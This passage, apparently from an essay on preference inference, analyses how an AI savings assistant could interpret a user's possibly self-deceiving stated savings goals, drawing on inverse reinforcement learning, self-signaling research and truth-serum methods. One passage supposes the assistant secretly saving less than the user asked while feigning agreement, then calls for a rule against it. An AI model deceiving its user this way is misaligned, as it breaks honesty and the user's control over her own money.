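| Lying | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Self-deception | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.189 | 45% |
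| Unmotivated error | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 32% |
| Real change | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 21% |

To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the numbers in each row and divides each product by their sum, 0.424. Self-deception gets 0.7 rather than 0.9 in the third column because a self-signaler might have named an even higher figure once a flattering answer had no consequences for her.

The first observation lowers the probability of lying from 20% to 3%, but leaves error more likely than self-deception, at 40% to 31%. The second observation makes self-deception more likely than error, but it is the more doubtful of the two. If self-deceivers' reports were flattering only 60% of the time, error would remain slightly more likely, at 37% to 35%.

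Even with the original numbers, Ana is probably not deceiving herself. An assistant that treated her 15% as false would overrule a real change of mind about one time in five.

More observations would help if they were independent. If three separate reports had each been more flattering than the assistant expected, for the same kind of reason, it would multiply by 0.9 or 0.5 three times, and the probability of self-deception would reach 72%. But if Ana formed one mistaken belief and repeated it three times, the assistant has only one piece of evidence.

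### Behavior alone cannot separate preferences from biases

An assistant might try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring what Ana says and watching what she does. Computer scientists call the general method inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's choices and infers a reward function, which lists how much the person values each outcome, to explain them. Early versions assumed that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn without that assumption.

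They describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function, R, contains what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behavior, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π, where

p(R) = π

Any reward function R can explain any behavior π if it is paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

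Suppose Ana saves 4% of her income. She might want to save 10% and give in to temptation. But the following explanations fit her behavior equally well:

- She wants exactly what she does and chooses perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all and acts from habit.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these three, silly as they seem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The three are among the simplest available, because a program can build each of them from the behavior in a few steps. A realistic account of Ana needs much more detail, such as how strongly each bias affects her and when. And for any realistic account, there is another of about the same length that reverses both her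 wants and her planner, so that she hates what she seems to love and is reliably bad at avoiding it.

The least certain claim in the argument is that realistic accounts are more complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and call a conjecture. But the reversed account alone shows that an assistant can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana likes saving or loathes it.

People do judge one another's wishes and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these beliefs from behavior alone. The paper calls them normative assumptions. An assistant needs them too, even when Ana tells it what she wants, because speaking is also behavior. Her words are evidence of her wishes only if the assistant assumes something about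 how the two are connected.

### How far later work relaxes the limit

Weak assumptions can be enough to make progress. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added a second assumption, either that the person is close to choosing well or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Each of these rules out the reversed explanation.

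The team tested this with simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning an agent's biases from data sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned them planned so imprecisely that it lost more accuracy than it gained.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) got much better results by training a model to infer wants directly from behavior, using examples in which the wants were known. The model came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred the goal about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method requires that the person it is later used on behave like the people in the training examples, but nobody has to describe that behavior in advance.

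This is an advance for robots, because an engineer can say what a robot arm was supposed to pick up. But to build the training examples for Ana's assistant, someone would have to know what thousands of savers truly wanted. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, and they may deceive themselves in their answers too.

The alternative is to specify the biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) estimates a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. When a few actions fit several explanations, it keeps them all and gives each a probability. These probabilities also predict how plausible human judges find each explanation. But Schwarzer and colleagues cite proofs that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what people want, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an almost unlimited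 error in the conclusions.

Assuming that people choose sensibly can still be useful. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) note that several reward functions can fit the same choices even when the chooser is perfectly rational. But they also describe how Google Maps learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its routes by 16% to 24%. Unlike people saving for retirement, drivers find out quickly when they have chosen badly and have little reason to flatter themselves about the choice.

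Most of this work also assumes that people's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies someone who is still working out what is good for them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) show how difficult the problem is with real people. In three to five sessions within two weeks, 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answers to these comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

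Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An assistant should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well, but a self-deceiver's reasons may be part of the deception.

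### Why behavior is not a neutral standard

Choices often predict later choices better than words do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent predicted 74% of their later choices when given the earlier ones, and 71% when given only the instructions. With just two earlier choices, it predicted as well as it did with the instructions. But Ellis and Huang scored the agent against what people chose next, so a bias that affected both sets of choices would have counted as part of people's preferences.

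Temptation is one such bias. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models online content as having a value to the user and a separate appeal that affects what they click on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses theories of inconsistent preferences to explain why the time people spend on a platform may not show what they want from it. If Ana saves 4% because she can't resist restaurants, she wants to save more than her bank statements suggest.

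Some researchers therefore put more trust in what people say after reflection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) does this but concedes that people's true preferences may be impossible to find out. To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, the researchers asked participants to build news feeds for imaginary people. They admit that this may have made the answers less representative of what participants wanted for themselves.

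Self-signaling can interfere with tests for temptation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a test that offers people immediate and delayed rewards and makes small changes before each choice. If the changes affect their choices only when one reward is immediate, temptation is a better explanation than uncertainty about the future. An assistant could similarly compare what Ana will transfer tonight with what she will commit to for next January. If she chooses a higher rate for January, she may be free of temptation when she thinks ahead, but she may also be enjoying a prudent resolution before she has to give up any money.

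*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that people will sometimes pay to make their own options worse, because the worse options tempt them less, but only if they expect trouble with self-control. So if Ana accepts a penalty for early withdrawals, she probably expects to be tempted, unless she likes what accepting it implies about her. If she refuses, she may be too optimistic about her self-control, like the gym members who remembered more visits than they had made.

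Behavior can be self-signaling even when nobody asks about it. Bénabou and Henkel report that Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) found Indonesian bank customers wanted a "platinum" credit card more than a card with identical benefits but without the label. Fewer customers wanted the platinum card after describing something they were proud of, as if they needed less reassurance. An assistant that inferred a taste for premium banking from their applications would have missed this apparent need for reassurance.

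Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report a similar result with food, from a study by Dhar and Wertenbroch. Shoppers would pay relatively more for a virtuous item, such as an apple, when the alternatives included indulgent items, such as cookies, so that choosing the apple showed self-control. They would pay relatively more for an indulgent item when all the alternatives were indulgent too. Their tastes were presumably the same in both cases, but the choice revealed something different about them in each.

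Ana's choice between two equally prudent savings accounts therefore probably reflects what she thinks of their terms. Her choice between a savings account and a holiday is also a sign to her of what kind of person she is, and it is the choice her assistant most needs to interpret.

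## Correcting reports and when to leave them alone

If Ana's assistant suspects that she doesn't really want to save 15%, it can pay her for accuracy, show her what she said before, change the question, adjust her figure, or do nothing. Most of the evidence for the first four concerns questions about memories, which have right answers. Her report of what she wants now is the hardest to correct.

### Paying for accuracy

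Rewarding people for the right answer gives them a reason to search their memory and face what they find. Zimmermann (2020) concluded in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* that such rewards reduce motivated reasoning. According to Bénabou and Henkel, a surprise reward ten times the usual size helped people use month-old bad news about their IQ rank. Telling people at the first session that they would have to estimate their rank a month later also helped. Neither method made a difference for people who had received good news.

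Payment had much less effect on the Kenyan parents' answers. In Müller's survey, the share who correctly recalled how many children they had once wanted rose with payment from 34% to 44% among those who had no more than that number, and from 24% to 26% among those who had more. Doubling the payment from one third to two thirds of median hourly earnings did not improve recall further.

The studies differ in many ways, but the time elapsed may matter most. After a month, people could apparently still recall the bad news if they had reason to, but Müller thinks many parents no longer could after ten years. To help Ana remember a wish, an assistant should therefore act early, for instance by telling her when she states the wish that it will ask about it again in five years.

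The assistant can't pay Ana for accuracy about what she wants now, because nobody has the correct answer. It could offer to pay her at sixty if what she then says she wants matches her forecast. But she could collect the money by repeating the forecast, so a bet meant to improve the earlier report would make the later one unreliable.

### Showing people what they said

A stored conversation is useful even when the person has forgotten what they wanted at the time. Without one, a person asked about a past wish may only repeat their present one, as most of the young women in the Kenyan survey did.

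But people can still explain away a figure given on its own. In *The motivated memory of noise*, Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025) gave people a message about their relative intelligence and told them how reliable it was. Two days later, the researchers reminded everyone of the message but reminded only some people of its reliability. Among those who had received bad news, people who weren't reminded of the reliability remembered the message as less reliable than people who were, and they kept too high an opinion of their intelligence. In another version, the messages were wrong more often than right, so a positive message was really bad news. People tended to remember these positive messages as more reliable than they were.

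Suppose Ana decided on 10% five years ago after a month of careful planning. If her assistant reminds her only of the figure, she can dismiss it as a passing thought. Hagenbach and colleagues' result suggests that the assistant should also store how sure she was and why.

A record can show what Ana said, but she could still decide that the old wish doesn't matter. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Drobner and Goerg (2024) in which people received signals about their IQ. Those who did not expect to learn the truth rated IQ as more relevant to success at work or in their studies if the signals were good, and less relevant if they were bad.

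Many people also avoid looking at evidence that might contradict what they believe. In an experiment by González-Jiménez (2022), some people with low test scores received high status in their group by chance. They ended up as confident as the high scorers, and they stayed confident partly by checking the available feedback less often. Müller found that when women were offered money to see their old answer about how many children they wanted, about 70% of those who had exactly that number accepted. The share was about 50% among women with one more child than they had wanted, 40% among those with two more and 30% among those with three more.

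People can use even a small obstacle as an excuse to avoid information. Momsen and Ohndorf (2020) found no avoidance when shoppers could learn for free about the harm a product did, but some avoided the information once it cost two cents. In Grossman's (2014) experiment, people avoided information less when they had to say whether they wanted it, and almost never when they got it by default and had to refuse it. By analogy, an assistant could show Ana the old conversation whenever the subject comes up, unless she asks it not to.

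Shang and colleagues built a fuller version of this for communication styles. Employees rated themselves, then saw their ratings beside the AI system's. The display marked differences of two points or more in red and showed the messages behind each rating and the number of examples the system had found. Employees could flag mistakes. If an assistant showed Ana its evidence about her savings in the same way, she could correct its mistakes as well as her own.

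Sometimes it is better not to bring up what a person said they wanted in the past. Müller suggests that parents may avoid their old answers because they don't want to feel that a child was unwanted, or because they fear that feeling this way would make it harder to care for all their children well. A parent of four planning next year's budget has little use for an accurate memory of wanting two children, and it might hurt.

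### Changing what an answer reveals

Requiring an active choice works well for records because opening them is the respectable thing to do. It could backfire when the assistant asks Ana what she wants. In Adena and Huck (2020), an opera house asked people booking tickets online to donate to disadvantaged schoolchildren. Some could continue without donating. Others could decline only by ticking a box that said either "No, thank you" or that they had already donated, and this group gave more. The opera house could see who donated in both cases, so Bénabou and Henkel attribute the difference to self-image. Having to refuse explicitly made the unflattering answer harder to give, whether or not it was true.

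Asking for concrete instructions can likewise prevent one distortion and encourage another. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated much less when they had to write explicit rules for a machine than when they could set a vague dial. In an experiment without machines, Hamman and colleagues (2010) let people delegate the decision of how to split money with a stranger. Participants sought out intermediaries with a record of favoring the person who hired them, and then felt less responsible for the selfish result. If Ana can say "be sensible", she may similarly come to prefer an assistant that interprets the phrase conveniently. Asking her for a percentage prevents this, but she would also infer more about herself from saying "6%" than from saying "be sensible", which gives her a reason to say 15% instead.

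An assistant can instead make the honest answer less revealing. In research by Gneezy and colleagues (2012), more people bought a product when the seller offered a discounted price than when they could name their own. Buyers learn little about their own generosity from paying a low price that someone else has set, though some may just have disliked having to think of a number. Similarly, Prelec argues that a smoker who accepts a cigarette to please a host learns less about himself than one who lights up alone. If the assistant proposes 6% and gives an ordinary reason for it, such as this year's rent, Ana can agree without calling herself imprudent, but she may also agree with whatever it proposes.

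Whether the assistant should ask one question or offer a list of options depends on who is listening. An experiment by Bénabou and colleagues suggests that a list draws less self-flattery when people answer in private, and a single question draws less when they answer in public, though neither difference was quite statistically significant. So the assistant might offer Ana a range of rates when she is alone, and ask her about a single rate when her husband is in the room.

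### Using other people's answers

Ana could also talk her answer over with someone, but a couple discussing how prudent they are may settle on the more flattering opinion. Oprea and Yuksel (2022) had people estimate their chances of having scored in the top half of an IQ test, then paired people from the same half and let each see the other's estimate change. The more pessimistic partner moved a long way toward the more optimistic one, who hardly moved at all. This didn't happen when the estimates concerned a random number. Kogan and colleagues (2025) found that groups of six who had worked on a problem together were about as biased toward good news about their performance as individuals were.

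Another method uses other people's answers without having people discuss them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

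Suppose thousands of savers each want either 6% or 15%, and they know only that the share who want 6% is either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. If Ana wants 6%, she takes this as a sign that the wish is common, and she predicts that 58% of savers share it. Savers who want 15% predict 42%. For each answer, the score is

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. If 70% of savers really do want 6%, the average prediction is about 53%, so an answer of 6% scores 0.28 and an answer of 15% scores −0.43. If only 30% want 6%, the two scores are reversed. Ana thinks the first case is 70% likely, so she expects to score 0.07 by telling the truth and −0.22 by saying 15%.

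Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items, even when they also had an incentive to exaggerate. The method worked better than asking people to swear to tell the truth.

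The serum cannot correct a belief that Ana holds sincerely. If she has convinced herself that she wants 15%, she will take that as a sign that 15% is common, and will still expect the best reward for saying 15%. The serum rewards her for saying what she believes, which she was already doing. It might help with a report she privately doubts, if the reward mattered more to her than the comfort of making the report. It also requires many respondents who expect one another to be honest, so a company could use it to survey its customers, but an assistant could not use it on Ana alone.

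### Discounting the figure

If the assistant can't get a better report, it can adjust the one it has. In the example with two types of saver, low types want 6% and high types want 15%, and when the assistant does exactly what people say, 75% of reports of 15% are true. The best single estimate of what someone who says 15% wants is then

0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 6 = 12.75%

"Best" here means having the smallest average squared error. But this estimate, like any other between the two wishes, is wrong for every saver.

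| Reports of 15% that are true | Best single estimate | Too low for high types by | Too high for low types by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.75% | 2.25 points | 6.75 points |
| 60% | 11.4% | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

In the last row, everyone reports 15%. The estimate of 10.5% is what the assistant would have guessed without asking, so the report gives it no information.

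Even when the report is informative, discounting it may not help. Of the 400 people who say 15% in the first row, 300 are exactly right and 100 are off by nine points. An assistant that believes them all is off by 2.25 points on average, while one that estimates 12.75% for everyone is off by 3.4 points. Discounting is better only if large errors are disproportionately harmful, as they may be for someone who can't pay the rent.

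Discounting also changes what people say once they know about it. A low type who exaggerates now ends up at 12.75% instead of 15%, so she loses 2.25 units of utility from the exaggeration instead of 3. The share of low types who exaggerate rises from a third to 78%, and only 56% of reports of 15% are true. If the assistant responds by lowering its estimate to 11.1%, the loss from exaggerating falls to about 1.7 units. A low type gets 2 units of good news from exaggerating even when everyone does it, so all low types exaggerate, and the estimate falls to 10.5%.

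No level of discounting stops this process partway. If a share s of the reports is true, the assistant's best estimate is 6 + 9s. Exaggerating then makes a low type worse off by 3s, but the good news is worth 4s to her, which is always more. The assistant would have learned more by taking people at their word, because then a low type who exaggerates gets the full 15%. This depends on the numbers in the example. If good news that was certain were worth 2.5 instead of 4, low types would tell the truth from the start and the assistant would have nothing to discount.

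In the example, the assistant does not need to discount a report of 6%, because nobody says it to feel prudent. In real life, the assistant would have to know which answer a person finds flattering, since some people would rather seem carefree.

### The report as an error

The remedies so far assume that a flattering report should be corrected. The simplest argument for this is that the assistant should record 6% because Ana wants 6%, even though she said something else, and she will have to live with the result. If the assistant averages her five wishes, recording this one as 15% would cost her an extra €720 a year on an income of €40,000. Bénabou and Henkel give other examples of harm from such errors, including people who overestimate their own generosity and give away more than makes them happy.

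The argument is strong for memories and forecasts, because they can be factually wrong. For a present wish, it depends on treating the hidden trait in the self-signaling model as what Ana really wants. Prelec calls the value she gets from an outcome a "deep desire", but the model doesn't imply that a deep desire is wise or that she would endorse it. If her 6% comes mostly from a weakness for restaurants, she could reasonably object to an assistant that treated the 6% as what she really wants.

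### Good news as a benefit

Prelec argues that a full analysis of costs and benefits should also include the pleasure of good news. If Ana takes her own words at face value and the assistant does as she says, she loses 3 units in savings by reporting 15% but gains 4 in good news. She is better off by 1 overall, and an assistant that openly corrected her would leave her worse off.

By this reasoning, Ana would do best if the assistant agreed that she was a keen saver but secretly saved 6%, because she would keep the 4 units and lose nothing. Anyone who counts good news as a benefit therefore needs a separate rule against deceiving her.

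The benefit also disappears on average among people who discount their own flattery. Suppose the assistant does exactly what the 600 savers in the example say. Compared with a world in which everyone is honest, the 100 low types who exaggerate gain a total of 300 units of good news, but the 300 high types lose a total of 300 because saying 15% no longer proves to them that they mean it. The exaggerators also lose 300 units in unwanted saving, and nobody gains anything to offset that loss.

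The value of the good news therefore depends on whether Ana believes her own words. If she does, the assistant has some reason not to spoil her pleasure, at least when little money is at stake. If she doesn't, she is paying to avoid an admission, and the assistant could help her more by making the admission easier.

### Useful confidence

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, argue that an inflated self-image can be useful as well as pleasant, because it can offset people's tendency to give too little weight to later benefits when the effort is due now. Believing that they will probably succeed makes the later benefits look larger.

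Suppose keeping to a budget takes Ana 10 units of effort, and success would be worth 30 units to her later. Planning ahead, she should try if her chance of success is above one third. But when the time comes, she counts later benefits at only 60% of their value, so she will try only if she thinks her chance is above 56%. If her chance is really 40%, an accurate belief makes her give up on a plan that would gain her 2 units on average (0.4 × 30 − 10). Believing that it is 60% would get her to try. But if her real chance is 20%, the same belief gets her to try a plan that loses her 4 units on average.

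In an experiment by Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2019), which Bénabou and Henkel review, overconfident people worked harder at a dull computer task, and their effort fell significantly when feedback corrected their beliefs. The feedback resembles an assistant's correction, though working harder at a dull task isn't necessarily better for anyone. A field study of sex workers in Kolkata by Ghosal and colleagues (2022) is closer to Ana's case. After eight weekly group sessions meant to improve their self-image, participants saved more and took better care of their health. But the kinder view of their work that the sessions encouraged may have been true, so the study doesn't show that false beliefs help.

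This argument is a reason to leave some of Ana's convenient beliefs alone, but not others. Thinking of herself as a keen saver may help her save, which her later selves also want. Believing that her later selves will be happy with 6% doesn't motivate her to save, and believing that she doesn't need an automatic transfer could lead her to turn down one that would help.

### A wish to become a saver

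Ana may also mean something different by "want". In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A reluctant addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and Frankfurt holds that the addict can identify with the second desire even while giving in to the first. Similarly, Ana may feel like saving 6% but want to act on her wish to save 15%. If so, an assistant that "corrected" her to 6% would be favoring the desire she rejects.

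Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people can work toward valuing something they don't yet fully value, as when someone takes a music class in order to come to love music. They act on reasons they only partly understand, and expect to understand them better once they have changed. If Ana is aspiring, 15% describes the tastes she is trying to develop rather than her present ones.

Someone who says she wants to save more may be aspiring to become a saver, which takes action, or self-signaling, which means looking for evidence that she already is one. The assistant could test which it is by offering to raise Ana's rate from 6% to 7% this month, with further increases if she is happy with it. If she keeps accepting the increases, the assistant has good reason to treat 15% as her goal. If she turns down every increase but keeps naming 15%, saying the figure is probably enough to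 make her feel like a saver.

The evidence is mixed on whether saying such things leads people to act on them. Tonke (2025) found that telling people that a "responsible citizen" pays their utility bills made them see themselves as more responsible. They also paid more during the three-month campaign and in the eight months after it. But in experiments by Khan and Dhar (2006), people who had imagined volunteering rated themselves as more helpful and were then more likely to choose a luxury over something practical. Clot and colleagues (2016) found that people who imagined doing an environmental task took more money from a shared pool afterwards, particularly if they had imagined choosing the task freely and doing it without pay. Naming a high rate for next January is also freely chosen and unpaid, so Ana might feel entitled to a treat afterwards, which is a reason to ask her for a small step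 straight away.

### Who has the last word

All these views let the assistant decide what Ana's words really mean, and she may object to that more than to any particular savings rate. Her objection matters in practice because the assistant will often be wrong, for instance when she has actually changed her mind.

She would also have no good way to defend herself, because the assistant can fit any answer into its theory. If she insists that she means it, the assistant can explain this as more self-deception, and if she hesitates, it can take that as an admission. And if she is making up her mind as she speaks, as Moran's view allows, there was no earlier wish for the assistant to defend.

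Prelec describes an adviser who works out what each choice would reveal, explains it and leaves the decision to the person. The adviser would tell the smoker only that he will smoke this cigarette if and only if he is destined to smoke forever. Prelec warns against asking people directly what their own choice would show, because someone who has already decided on a choice will interpret it too favorably. It is better to ask what a person with a given trait would do.

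Ana's assistant could ask her what a keen saver and a reluctant one would each say about next January, and what each would do about a transfer tonight. She may see that both would promise 15% for January, but only the keen saver would move the money tonight. She can then draw her own conclusion, or decline to. One weakness of this method is that it draws her attention to what her choice reveals about her. Falk (2021) found that people were less willing to give someone a painful electric shock for money when they could see themselves in a mirror or on a screen. Thinking about her character might likewise push Ana toward the prudent answer, regardless of what she wants.

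The assistant has much stronger reason to defer to her about what she wants now than about what she will want later. When she says she wants 15% now, she is speaking for herself, so the assistant can record that figure and keep its doubts in a note she can read and dispute. Her claim that she will want only 8% at sixty is a prediction about someone else, in Pettigrew's sense, who will have to live with the decision. The assistant can tell her that it expects a higher figure and show her why, as it would if she had misjudged next year's rent.
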